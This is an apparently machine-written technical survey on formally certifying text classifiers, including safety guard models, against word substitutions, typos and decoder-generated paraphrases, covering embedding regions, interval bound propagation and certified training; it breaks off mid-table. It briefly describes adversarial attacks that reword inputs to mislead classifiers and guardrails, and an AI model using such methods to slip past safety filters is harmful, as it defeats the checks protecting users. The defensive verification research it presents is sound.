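# Certifying text classifiers in continuous embedding space: when the guarantee holds for the tokens a decoder emits

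## What a certificate for a text classifier claims, and when it carries over to real text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or harmful or harmless for a message to a chatbot. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and small changes of wording can flip their labels. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, report a sentiment classifier that labelled "you've seen them a million times" negative, but positive after a typo changed "seen" to "sern".

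Testing finds such failures one at a time. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves that a system meets a written specification, aims to cover a whole set of inputs at once. For neural networks, its tools mostly work on continuous regions of vectors, while text consists of discrete tokens. A proof about vectors therefore does not automatically apply to text, and much of the difficulty in certifying text classifiers lies in extending the proof to text.

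### From tokens to class scores

A text classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses ready-made word vectors with 300 coordinates, so a 200-word review becomes 200 rows of 300 numbers. The paper's simplest network averages the word vectors and passes the average through two small layers to get a single score, where a score above zero means a positive review. Larger networks let the words influence one another before scoring, but they also turn embeddings into scores. When a network gives each class its own score, the label is the class with the highest score.

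After the embedding lookup, the network does ordinary arithmetic on real numbers, so it can compute a score for any rows of vectors, including a vector halfway between "good" and "fine" that belongs to no word. Verification tools depend on this, but it is also why their proofs can fail to apply to real text.

A decoder is a network that turns a vector into text. Its input, the latent vector, represents a whole sentence. At each position in the output, the decoder scores every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and emits a token, usually the top-scoring one. When a decoder feeds a classifier, the latent vector is mapped to token scores, then to tokens, embeddings, and class scores. Every step is smooth or nearly so except the choice of a token, which is discrete. As the latent vector moves gradually, the output stays the same until one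 word changes. A continuous region of latent vectors therefore decodes to a finite, scattered set of sentences.

From here on, we assume the decoder always emits the top-scoring token. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a decoder that samples from the full softmax distribution could in principle emit any sequence, and no useful guarantee could cover its output.

### Certificates, soundness and false alarms

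A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every member of a stated set. For example, if up to three letters in the sentence about the million times may change into neighbouring letters on the keyboard, Huang and colleagues count 2,951 variants. A certificate for that set would prove that the classifier labels all 2,951 negative. No such proof exists for the classifier that mislabels the variant with "sern". The certificate would not cover a sentence with four typos or a rewording with no typos, because both are outside the set.

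A method is sound if its certificates are never wrong about the set they name. Suppose the true scores of a sentence's variants run from 0.9 to 2.4, with zero as the border between negative and positive. A method that computes limits of 0.2 and 3.1 is sound here because the true scores lie between them, and since 0.2 is above zero, it has proved that every variant is positive. Searching for a misclassified variant and declaring the sentence safe when none is found is not sound, because the search can miss one. Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a classifier trained on adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that a search program picks because they mislead the network. Under an attack that used such a search, the classifier kept the right label on 74.9% of test sentences. When they checked every permitted combination of up to three typos, the figure fell to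 25.8%. The attack had therefore missed a misclassified variant for roughly half of the test sentences.

A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the method issues no certificate although the classifier labels every real variant correctly. With the same variants as before, a cruder method might compute limits of −0.4 and 3.9. Zero lies between these limits, so the method can't issue a certificate, even though no variant scores below 0.9. Soundness allows false alarms, and they are common. Huang and colleagues enumerated the permitted synonym swaps for a classifier with ordinary training and found that 69.8% of test sentences kept the right label under all of them. But their bounding method failed to prove this for most sentences on classifiers that had not been trained for verification, so many of those failures must have been false alarms.

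### Why the tools want continuous regions

A certificate can cover a finite set of texts instead of a continuous region. If the set is small, one can run the classifier on each member. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which concerns the guard models that filter a chatbot's answers, defines a model as perfectly robust on such a set if it gives the same safety label to an answer and each of its machine-written paraphrases. Checking a dozen paraphrases takes a dozen runs and proves robustness only for those dozen sentences.

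The lists of variants grow quickly. In Huang and colleagues' data, three typos give up to 1,436,026 variants of a single film-review sentence. On a news data set, they could not enumerate the variants for more than two typos. Jia and colleagues let every word of a review change to a similar word, which gave a median of 10^31 variants per review and a maximum of 10^271. *SAFER* (2020) states formally that, without further knowledge of the classifier's structure, one has to check every candidate sentence, and that the number of candidates grows exponentially.

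A verifier can check a region without enumerating the sentences in it, because a few numbers describe the region however many sentences it holds. The most common kind of region, a box, needs only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. Some verifiers push those limits through the network layer by layer, and Huang and colleagues' version needs two passes per sentence whether there are fifty variants or a million. Others treat the coordinates as unknowns and look for a solution that breaks the specification, which also requires real numbers that can vary. In computer vision, using a region needs no further justification because, as Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification*, every point in the space is a valid image. In text, a small change to the embedding of "good" generally gives a point that matches no word.

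Randomised smoothing avoids regions altogether by replacing the classifier with a majority vote over many random alterations of the input. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words at random, fills in similar ones, and takes the most common label. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not the original network. It also relies on sampling, which leaves a small chance that it is wrong, so Casadio and colleagues do not count such methods as sound.

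### The containment rule

Z is the latent region, the set of latent vectors that stand for variants of one text. D(Z) is the set of token sequences that the decoder emits from Z, and E(D(Z)) is the set of their embeddings. R is the relaxed region, the continuous set of vectors that the verifier works on.

**Containment rule.** If E(D(Z)) lies inside R, and the classifier's label is constant on R, then the label is constant on D(Z).

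*Proof.* Take any sequence s in D(Z); its embedding E(s) belongs to E(D(Z)) and hence to R. The label is the same everywhere on R, so s has that label, and so has every other sequence in D(Z). ∎

Several papers use forms of the same reasoning. Huang and colleagues verify on a larger, more tractable set than the one they care about, and note that a proof on the larger set covers the smaller. Jia and colleagues apply the reasoning at the end of the network, to the set of possible losses. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, state it for an image decoder followed by a classifier. They find an intermediate set, show that it contains all the decoder's outputs, then show that the classifier behaves as desired on the whole set.

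The logic is simple, and the difficulty is in establishing its two conditions, that every emitted sequence lies inside R and that the label is constant on R. Enlarging R makes the first condition easier to establish but the second harder, because a larger R includes more vectors on which the label may change.

The converse is false, because a classifier can give the same label to every text the decoder can emit without giving that label to every point in a region containing their embeddings. Suppose the decoder emits one token, either "superb" with embedding 1 or "decent" with embedding −1. The classifier computes |v| − 0.5 from the embedding v and labels the text positive when the result is above zero. Both tokens score 0.5, so the label is the same for everything the decoder can emit. The interval R from −1 to 1 contains both embeddings, but it also contains v = 0, where the score is −0.5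 and the label flips. The guarantee about text is therefore true, but it can't be proved by showing that the label is constant on R.

Even a complete verifier, one that always decides correctly whether the label is constant on a region, would report that it is not constant on R, so imprecise arithmetic is not the cause. The point that gets a different label corresponds to no text. Mirman and colleagues describe a similar problem with images. They want to prove that a baldness classifier gives the same answer for a head seen from different angles. Any method that includes all the averages of its endpoints must also include the pixel-by-pixel average of a photograph and its mirror image, which is not a photograph of anyone. They address this by covering the decoder's output with many short line segments and small boxes instead of a single convex region.

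Without the containment condition, a certificate can give a false guarantee, which is worse than the missing guarantee in the previous example. Suppose the decoder always emits "superb", at 1, R is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, and a different classifier labels everything below 0.9 positive and everything else negative. A sound verifier can correctly certify that the label is constant on R, but the classifier labels "superb", the only text the decoder emits, negative. Regions built from soft tokens, the probability-weighted averages that some methods use in place of the emitted token, can fail in this way.

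### Which set of text the guarantee is about

How hard it is to establish containment depends on where the set of texts comes from.

Finding a region that covers the embeddings of all permitted tokens is easiest when the alternatives are listed in advance. Jia and colleagues give each word a list of permitted replacements, so that "films" may become "movies" and "made" may become "delivered", and the set of allowed inputs consists of every sentence that picks one entry per position. No decoder is involved, and these lists take the place of D(Z). Since the embedding of each entry is known, a region that contains them all, such as a convex hull or a box, can be calculated directly. The listed replacements may still be unsuitable. Jia and colleagues drew theirs from the nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart, then filtered them with a language model so that the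 altered sentence would still read naturally. Even so, a swap that is harmless in a film review can matter elsewhere. Casadio and colleagues mention that changing "good" to "best" may alter whether one sentence follows from another.

With a decoder, the set of possible sequences is still finite, but nobody has a list of it. The decoder's weights determine which sequences D(Z) contains. Decoding a few thousand sample points from Z doesn't establish the full set, because it can miss a sequence that appears only in a very small part of the region. Containment therefore has to be proved for the decoder itself before any question about the classifier comes up.

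The remaining approach represents each sentence in a sample by a single vector (a sentence embedding, or the internal state of the network just before its final layer) and draws a region R around those vectors. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) does this with the internal states that 10,000 harmful prompts produce in a guardrail classifier, and verifies only the last layer. In terms of the rule, E is now the whole network up to that layer, and there is no Z or D. R contains the vectors of the sample sentences by construction, but which other sentences map into it is unknown, because the map from text to vector has no inverse. This mismatch between region and sentences is called the embedding gap. A proof on R holds for the last layer, but it applies to a new prompt only if that prompt's vector lies in R.

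### Why anyone would put a decoder in front

Substitution lists are the easiest to handle, but they can miss paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" ask the same question but differ in length and share almost no words, so no word-by-word list leads from one to the other. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude paraphrase attacks from what they verify.

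A decoder can define such a set without an explicit formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, did this for images. Some variations, such as a change of lighting, are nearly impossible to capture in equations, so they trained a generator on pairs of original and altered images. The set then contains everything the generator can produce from latent vectors within a ball of fixed radius. They also proposed testing the set by measuring the distance from a real altered image to the closest image the generator can produce from within the ball.

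Text decoders appear to turn nearby latent vectors into similar sentences. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov et al., 2025) encodes a question as a latent vector, samples vectors around it, and decodes them into rewordings that mislead a model for marking objects in images. On most of the models attacked, this worked better than earlier methods, by up to a factor of two. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang et al., 2025) places a decoder directly in front of text classifiers. It adds random noise to a sentence's latent vector, decodes the result, and searches for the largest noise level at which the label survives with a chosen frequency, such as 70%. This is an estimate from samples and allows many label changes, so it is far from a certificate, but it does show that a latent neighbourhood can be a workable description of the sentences close to a given one.

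A proof about the classifier cannot show whether the neighbourhood contains the right sentences. *Generate and Verify* (2020) used an image decoder to verify a vision network, and its guarantee holds relative to the inputs that the decoder generates. Decoders also change the meaning of sentences, and these changes are hard to detect. Zinkovich and colleagues hand-labelled 310 pairs of original and reworded questions, produced by their own method and by rival ones, and compared their labels with those of a language model judge. With a simple instruction, fewer than half of the pairs that the judge accepted were valid paraphrases. Their best combination of instruction and filters raised the share to about two thirds.

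If D(Z) includes sentences that mean something else, certification requires one label for texts whose correct labels may differ, and a good classifier will fail to be certified. If D(Z) leaves out a paraphrase that users write, the classifier can still be certified, but the guarantee doesn't cover that paraphrase.

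## Drawing a region around word substitutions

Certifying a classifier against word substitution involves choosing substitutes for each word, looking up their embeddings, and enclosing those embeddings in a region that a verifier can handle. The guarantee's usefulness depends on which substitutes are chosen, and the choice of region affects how often the verifier raises a false alarm.

### Choosing the substitutes

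Jia and colleagues draw each word's substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours in a space of counter-fitted vectors, which keeps antonyms apart. A neighbour must also lie within a fixed distance, so an unusual word may have fewer than eight substitutes, or none. The counter-fitted vectors are used only to choose substitutes, and the classifier takes a different set of vectors as input.

Jia and colleagues' language-model filter scores the passage from six words before the position to six words after it, once with the original word and once with the substitute. The substitute stays on the list if the logarithm of the passage's probability falls by no more than 5, so the altered passage may be up to about 150 times less probable than the original. They apply this filter only at test time, and train the classifier against every neighbour so that it doesn't specialise in the sentences that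 one language model happens to accept.

Some odd substitutions remain on the lists. When Jia and colleagues attacked their own classifiers, the attack changed "not the worst movie I ever saw" to "not the toughest movie I ever saw", and a "badly written" show to a "desperately written" one. A certificate has to cover such sentences too, although hardly anyone would write them.

The substitution lists depend only on the original sentence, and each word may change only once. An earlier attack recomputed the lists after every change, so one word could change several times and drift from its original meaning. Fixed lists prevent this drift and allow any entry at one position to be combined with any entry at another. The positions are therefore independent, and a region can be built one position at a time. Sentence length is also fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

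A simpler defence is to give a word and all its neighbours the same embedding, so that no substitution can change the classifier's input and verification is unnecessary. However, this also merges words that are not neighbours. If A is a neighbour of B, and B of C, then all three get the same embedding, even when A and C have little in common. Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words and found that 19,122 words fell into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". No sentiment classifier can work if those four words have the same embedding. Separate regions avoid the problem because they can overlap. The region for "good" may contain "decent", and the region for "decent" may contain "mediocre", without the region for "good" containing "mediocre".

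Words without neighbours never change, so a classifier can be certified by relying on them and ignoring the rest of the text. Words missing from the counter-fitted vocabulary have no neighbours, so Jia and colleagues deleted them from the film reviews before classifying the reviews.

*S-GBT* (2026), a method for certifying classifiers against word substitution, still defines each word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a Euclidean distance. Its certificates, like those of earlier methods, don't cover an attacker who uses a different thesaurus.

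### A box at every position

Let S(i) be the list for position i, including the original word, and let E(w) be the embedding of word w. Jia and colleagues take the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the words in S(i). For each coordinate j, its limits are

ℓᵢⱼ = min E(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max E(w)ⱼ, taken over all w in S(i).

The box contains every listed word by construction, so the sequence of boxes contains every permitted sentence. This satisfies the first condition of the containment rule.

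However, a box also contains points that combine coordinates from different words. Suppose the list for one position is "good", "fine" and "great", with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the classifier labels the text positive when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero. The three words score 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so all of them are positive. The box around them is the unit square. Its corner (0, 0) takes its first coordinate from "fine" and its second from "good", and it scores −0.5. This point is not the embedding of any word on the list, but it prevents the verifier from certifying the text.

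The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. A box in 300 dimensions has 2³⁰⁰ corners, and a list of nine words can occupy at most nine of them.

Jia and colleagues reduce the waste by changing the vectors instead of the shape. They add a layer that processes each word separately, train it with the rest of the classifier, and draw the box around the layer's outputs. In the example, a layer that computes x₁ + x₂ would turn the three words into 1, 1 and 2. The box would then be the interval from 1 to 2, where the lowest score is 0.5, so the false alarm disappears. Passing the original square through the same layer would instead give the interval from 0 to 2, which still includes the output for the bad corner.

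The box can be drawn at a later point in the network as long as it contains every vector that the remaining layers can receive. That point must come before the network combines information from different words, because afterwards each vector can depend on the substitution lists of several words. Training for certification also makes the extra layer more useful. In a convolutional network trained this way, the box around the layer's output vectors was narrower, relative to the spread of the vocabulary, than the box around the original vectors for 78.2% of the words that had neighbours. With ordinary training, the share was 54.5%.

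### The convex hull

The convex hull of a list consists of all weighted averages of its embeddings:

H(i) = { Σ λ_w E(w) : λ_w ≥ 0, Σ λ_w = 1 }, where both sums run over the words w in S(i).

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every word on the list. For "good", "fine" and "great", it is the triangular half of the square above the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which excludes the corner (0, 0). Every point in the triangle satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so the lowest score is 0.5 and certification succeeds.

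The lowest score on the triangle equals the lowest score of a real word, and this holds for every linear function. Let f(v) = a·v + b, and let v be the weighted average Σ λ_w E(w). Because the weights sum to one,

f(v) = Σ λ_w f(E(w)).

The score of an average is therefore the average of the scores, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. The word with the lowest score is in the hull, so the minimum over the hull equals the minimum over the words. The same holds for the maximum.

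A verifier can thus find the minimum and maximum of a linear function over a hull by computing the function once per word, without working out the hull's edges or faces. Huang and colleagues use this in the first layer of their networks, where each unit applies a linear function and then a non-decreasing one, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Non-decreasing functions preserve order, so the outputs of these units also reach their minimum and maximum at the corners of the region.

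The argument applies only to the first layer, because later layers are not linear in the embeddings. A convex hull removes the false alarms that come from mixing coordinates of different words, but it still contains averages that match no word. For example, the earlier classifier |v| − 0.5 reached its minimum at zero, halfway between two words.

The positions are independent, so the hull of all permitted sentences is the product of the hulls at each position. For a 200-word review with nine entries on each list, 1,800 weights describe a region that contains about 10¹⁹⁰ sentences.

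### At most δ substitutions: the simplex

So far, every word in the text could change at once. Often the specification allows only a few changes, and Huang and colleagues call the maximum δ. A box can't enforce such a limit. To contain every sentence with one change, it has to contain every alternative at every position, so it also contains the sentence in which every word has changed. The hull of the permitted sentences would enforce the limit, but the number of sentences grows exponentially with δ, and Huang and colleagues considered the hull infeasible to work with.

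Their solution is a region with far fewer corners. Let x₀ be the embedding of the whole original sentence, with the vectors of all its words joined into one long vector. Let p₁, …, p_M be the embeddings of all the sentences that differ from it by a single substitution. The region, which they call a simplex, is the convex hull of x₀ and the M points

zₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀).

Each of these points lies in the direction of one substitution but δ times as far away. Huang and colleagues state without proof that the simplex contains every sentence with up to δ substitutions, though the argument is short.

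*Proof.* Take a sentence with k substitutions at different positions, where k ≤ δ, and let p₁, …, p_k be the corresponding single-substitution sentences, renumbered if necessary. Each difference pₘ − x₀ is zero except at its own position, so the differences don't interfere, and the embedding of the sentence is

x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + … + (p_k − x₀) = (1 − k/δ) x₀ + (1/δ) z₁ + … + (1/δ) z_k.

The weights on the right are non-negative, because k ≤ δ, and they sum to (1 − k/δ) + k/δ = 1. The sentence is therefore a weighted average of the corners of the simplex. ∎

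The proof relies on each word having a fixed embedding. In a model with contextual embeddings, where a word's vector depends on its neighbours, one substitution would change the vectors at several positions, and the differences could no longer simply be summed. Huang and colleagues exclude such embeddings.

A 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word has 160 single substitutions, so its simplex has only 161 corners for any δ. But with δ = 3, the simplex covers 596,001 sentences.

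When δ is 1, the simplex is exactly the hull of the permitted sentences. For larger δ, some of its points lie outside the hull of any words. For example, suppose the original word is "great", at (1, 1), and δ is 2. The corner for swapping in "good" is at (1, 1) + 2·((1, 0) − (1, 1)) = (1, −1) in that position, with every other word unchanged. This point is outside both the triangle and the box, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is −0.5 there.

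The simplex overshoots because it doesn't limit each position separately. Every point in it has the form x₀ + Σ λₘ(pₘ − x₀), where the λₘ are non-negative and sum to at most δ. In a real sentence, the λₘ for each position also sum to at most 1, because a word can change only once. Without this second limit, the λₘ for a single position can sum to as much as δ.

If the score is linear, its minimum over the simplex is the original score minus δ times the largest drop from any single substitution. The minimum over real sentences is the original score minus the sum of the δ largest drops at different positions. The two minimums are equal if those drops are equal, and they differ most when one word matters much more than the others.

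Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, study the same problem for images in which an attacker may alter at most t pixels. They prove that the exact hull of the permitted images is the overlap of two regions, the box around all of them and a polytope that matches the simplex. With many pixels, the polytope has almost the same volume as the hull, but it gave much weaker proofs in their experiments, and once t exceeded 4, it proved fewer cases than the box alone. Volume is therefore a poor guide to a region's usefulness, because a few distant corners can make a bound much looser while adding almost no volume. They note that their setting also fits word replacement if a box encloses the substitutes of each word. However, the region then includes points such as (0, 0) again.

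### Finding the lowest score among the real sentences

A verifier can also enforce the limit on substitutions without drawing a tighter region. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents software that finds a linear function lying below the network's score for every permitted input. The verifier then minimises this function over the permitted sentences. If the minimum is above zero, so is the network's score for every one of those sentences.

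The linear function is a constant b plus a contribution cᵢ(w) from whichever word w stands at position i. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total over the first i words when exactly j of them have changed. With no changes, g(i, 0) is b plus the contributions of the first i original words. Otherwise,

g(i, j) = min { g(i−1, j) + cᵢ(original word), g(i−1, j−1) + lowest cᵢ among the substitutes }.

The first option keeps word i and the second replaces it. For a sentence of n words, the bound is the smallest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ). Filling in the table takes about n × δ steps, plus one vector multiplication for each word on the lists.

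For example, suppose a three-word text has b = −1.9 and its words contribute 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, so it scores 1.6. The lowest contributions among the substitutes are 1.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the largest drops at the three positions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. With δ = 2, the calculation replaces the first and third words and gives 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, which is a certificate. The simplex gives 1.6 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.2, and the hull without a limit on the number of changes gives 1.6 − 1.7 = −0.1. Both negative results are false alarms if the linear function is close to the true score.

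Xu and colleagues evaluate the linear function only at real word vectors, so this step does not use points such as (0, 0) and (1, −1). A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so the result is also the exact minimum over the hull of the permitted sentences, and the hull does not have to be constructed.

However, the calculation removes only the error of the last step. The software builds the linear function using lower and upper limits on values inside the network, which it gets from another bounding method. If those limits are loose, the linear function can be far below the true score, and minimising it exactly doesn't reduce that gap.

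### Balls around word vectors

A ball contains every point within a given distance ε of its centre. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) start with the original text instead of a list of substitutes, and look for the largest ball around the text's embedding on which the label stays constant. They call the radius of this ball the maximal safe radius.

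Calculating this radius exactly is infeasible for practical networks, so La Malfa and colleagues bound it from below and above. The lower limit comes from CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones, tools that propagate linear bounds through the network. This limit is a certificate because the label provably stays the same within that distance. The upper limit comes from a search for real substitutions that change the label, since the safe radius cannot exceed the distance to any of them.

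Under the containment rule, the certificate covers a word substitution if the new embedding lies inside the certified ball, which can be checked by measuring a distance. In one of the paper's illustrations, "odd" is close enough to "strange" to be a safe replacement, while "timeless" lies between the two limits and gets no guarantee. If several words change, the check uses their combined distance.

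How well a ball fits a list depends on where the ball is centred. The lowest value of a linear function on a Euclidean ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the length of its coefficient vector. For x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, that length is √2. A ball around "great" needs a radius of 1 to reach "good" and "fine". Its lowest score is 1.5 − √2, or about 0.09, so it certifies the list, which the box could not. A ball around "good" needs a radius of √2 to reach "fine", and its lowest score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, far below the box's.

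La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that their balls also contain points that match no sensible text. On film-review sentences, with embeddings learned alongside the classifier, the average certified radius for changing one word was 0.278 of the diameter of the embedding space when the embeddings had 5 dimensions, and 0.002 when they had 100. With a common 50-dimensional embedding, the certified radius averaged 0.007 of the diameter, far below the upper limit, which averaged 0.646, counting the full diameter wherever the search found nothing. The gap could come from loose bounds or from nearby points that get another label but belong to no word, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

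In some cases the certified radius exceeded the diameter. For certain film reviews and low-dimensional embeddings, La Malfa and colleagues could prove that replacing a particular word with any other word would leave the label unchanged, so the guarantee did not need a list of synonyms.

### Searching the hull instead of bounding it

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that neither balls nor boxes describe word substitutions well. A ball with a fixed radius can leave out some of the substitutes, and a box includes too much besides them. The excess can be large. For example, nine points in 300 dimensions span at most eight directions, so their convex hull has zero 300-dimensional volume, while the box around them usually has some.

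Dong and colleagues use the hull for training. They represent each altered word as a weighted average of the embeddings on its list, with weights from a softmax, so any softmax inputs give a point inside the hull. They then adjust these inputs step by step to make the classifier's prediction worse, and train the classifier on the result.

Such a search tends to end at averages that match no word. Dong and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, −Σ λ_w log λ_w. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when the weights are equal, so the penalty pushes the search towards real substitutions but doesn't guarantee that it reaches one. Classifiers trained with a suitable penalty withstood attacks better than those trained without one.

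None of this produces a certificate. The hull contains every permitted sentence, so the first condition of the containment rule holds, but a step-by-step search cannot establish the second, that the label is constant on the whole hull. Dong and colleagues therefore report how their classifiers performed against two attack programs. By contrast, the box of Jia and colleagues, the simplex of Huang and colleagues, the word-by-word minimisation of Xu and colleagues and the lower limit of La Malfa and colleagues all give bounds that hold for every sentence they cover.

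## Computing bounds on the classifier's output

The regions in the previous section meet the first condition of the containment rule. To meet the second, a verifier computes bounds on the class scores that hold for every point in a region.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, from the input to the class scores. It computes each layer's bounds from those of the previous layer, so it needs one rule for each kind of operation. In the rules below, each input xⱼ lies between ℓⱼ and uⱼ.

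An affine operation computes a·x + b from fixed weights a and a fixed number b. The result is largest when every positive weight multiplies an upper limit and every negative weight multiplies a lower limit. Jia and colleagues write the limits as a midpoint μ plus or minus a radius r:

μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2,

where |a| contains the absolute values of the weights. For x₁ − x₂ with both inputs between 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0 and the radius is 1, so the result lies between −1 and 1.

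If x lies between ℓ and u and the activation function σ is non-decreasing, then σ(x) lies between σ(ℓ) and σ(u). For example, ReLU maps the bounds −1 and 1 to 0 and 1.

These two rules are enough for networks of fully connected and convolutional layers. Recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, and attention layers, which combine information from several words, also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. A product x₁x₂ reaches its extremes when both factors are at a limit, so its limits are the smallest and the largest of

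ℓ₁ℓ₂, ℓ₁u₂, u₁ℓ₂ and u₁u₂.

For a dot product of two varying vectors, the verifier adds up the limits of the separate products.

Attention layers also apply softmax. Output c of a softmax is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible, which gives the upper limit

exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), where the sum runs over all j other than c.

Swapping ℓ and u gives the lower limit.

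In the final step, the verifier issues a certificate if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, or above zero if the network has a single score. Comparing separate bounds can fail even when the correct class always scores highest. Suppose two classes score h and h − 1, where h lies between 0 and 3. The first class always scores 1 higher, but its lower bound is 0 and the other's upper bound is 2. The verifier avoids this problem by computing bounds on the difference between the two scores, which it treats as a single affine function of the last hidden layer.

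Every rule is sound, so the final limits are too. However, each rule allows its inputs to take any combination of values within their limits, and many of those combinations never occur.

### A false alarm in three words

Take "good", "fine" and "great" again, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with a classifier that labels the text positive when

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.6·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

is above zero. "Good" and "fine" score 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and "great" scores 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. All three words are positive, and the lowest score is 0.5.

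For these words, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 2, so the first ReLU lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1. IBP's lower bound on the difference is therefore 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.1. This is below zero, so the verifier issues no certificate, which is a false alarm.

The error arises because IBP computes a separate interval for each ReLU and combines their worst cases, even though both ReLUs take the same sum as input. These worst cases can't occur together, because the first ReLU equals 0.5 only when the sum is 1 and the second equals 1 only when the sum is 2.

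Everywhere on the convex hull of the three words, the sum s lies between 1 and 2, and the score simplifies to 0.4s + 0.1, which is at least 0.5. An exact verifier would certify the whole hull, so the region does not cause the failure to certify here.

### Where to take the first interval

The verifier gets the lower bound of −0.1 by computing x₁ + x₂ for each word and then taking the smallest and largest sums. If it instead draws a box around the word vectors first, the sum ranges from 0 to 2. The first ReLU then lies between 0 and 1.5, the second lies between 0 and 1, and the lower bound drops to −0.6. Even an exact verifier could not certify this box, because the score at its corner (0, 0) is 0.

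Evaluating the first linear map once per word, before taking any interval, avoids this loss. Huang and colleagues do this at the corners of their simplex and use the interval rules from the second layer on.

Jia and colleagues, who add a learned layer that transforms each word separately, tested how much the position of the box matters. They measured certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. With the box after the learned layer, a convolutional network reached 72.5% on 1,000 development reviews. When they drew the box before the learned layer, or fed the pretrained word vectors directly into the classifier, they could not train a convolutional network above 52.2% on their development data. The network with the box before the layer can compute exactly the same functions as the one with the box after it, so the difference between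 those two comes from the bounds.

### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

IBP can certify almost nothing about a network with ordinary training. Both 2019 papers therefore include the bounds in the training objective. Besides the usual loss, which measures the error on the original text, they compute a worst-case loss. For this, they set the correct class to its lower limit and every other class to its upper limit. The combined loss is

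(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × worst-case loss,

where κ is between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues ended with κ at 0.8 for film reviews, and Huang and colleagues raised the weight of the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.75.

The worst-case loss is a function of the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. In the example above, if w replaces the weight 0.6, IBP's lower limit is 0.5 − w. Training on the worst-case loss lowers w, and at w = 0.4 the limit is 0.1, which is enough for a certificate. The lowest true score stays at 0.5, so training gains the certificate by tightening IBP's bound. Training also discourages large weights that cancel each other out, which may be one reason why networks trained this way are less accurate.

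The second ingredient is a region that grows during training. Let φ be a coordinate of the original word's vector, and ℓ and u the limits of the box in that coordinate. Jia and colleagues replace the limits with

φ − ε(φ − ℓ) and φ + ε(u − φ),

and raise ε from 0, where the box is a single point, to 1, where it has its full size. For film reviews this took 20 to 40 passes through the training data. They raised κ over the same period.

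Using the full box from the start lowered certified accuracy on the development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network, from 68.8% to 46.6% for the network that averages word vectors, and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. When Jia and colleagues also held κ, the weight of the worst-case loss, fixed from the start, the averaging network recovered to 66.3% and the LSTM to 62.0%. For these two networks, widening the box gradually therefore seems to matter most when κ is also rising. Holding only κ fixed did no harm, and the convolutional network reached 74.5%.

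Jia and colleagues also tested whether an LSTM could be both certifiable and able to remember. They trained it to decide whether the first and last words of a three- to ten-word sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but it first needed 50 passes of ordinary training to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution.

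### The 2019 results for word substitutions

Jia and colleagues tested their classifiers on 1,000 random film reviews from IMDB, each labeled positive or negative. Checking every permitted variant of each review was impossible, so they computed lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. The lower bound is certified accuracy. The upper bound is accuracy under a genetic attack, a search program that keeps 60 altered versions of a review and mutates and combines them for 40 rounds. They also compared certified training with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered reviews to the training data.

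| Training | Classifier | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Averaged word vectors | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Convolutional | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | LSTM | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | Averaged word vectors | 34.6 | 3.5 |
| Data augmentation | Convolutional | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Data augmentation | LSTM | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Certified | Averaged word vectors | 70.5 | 68.9 |
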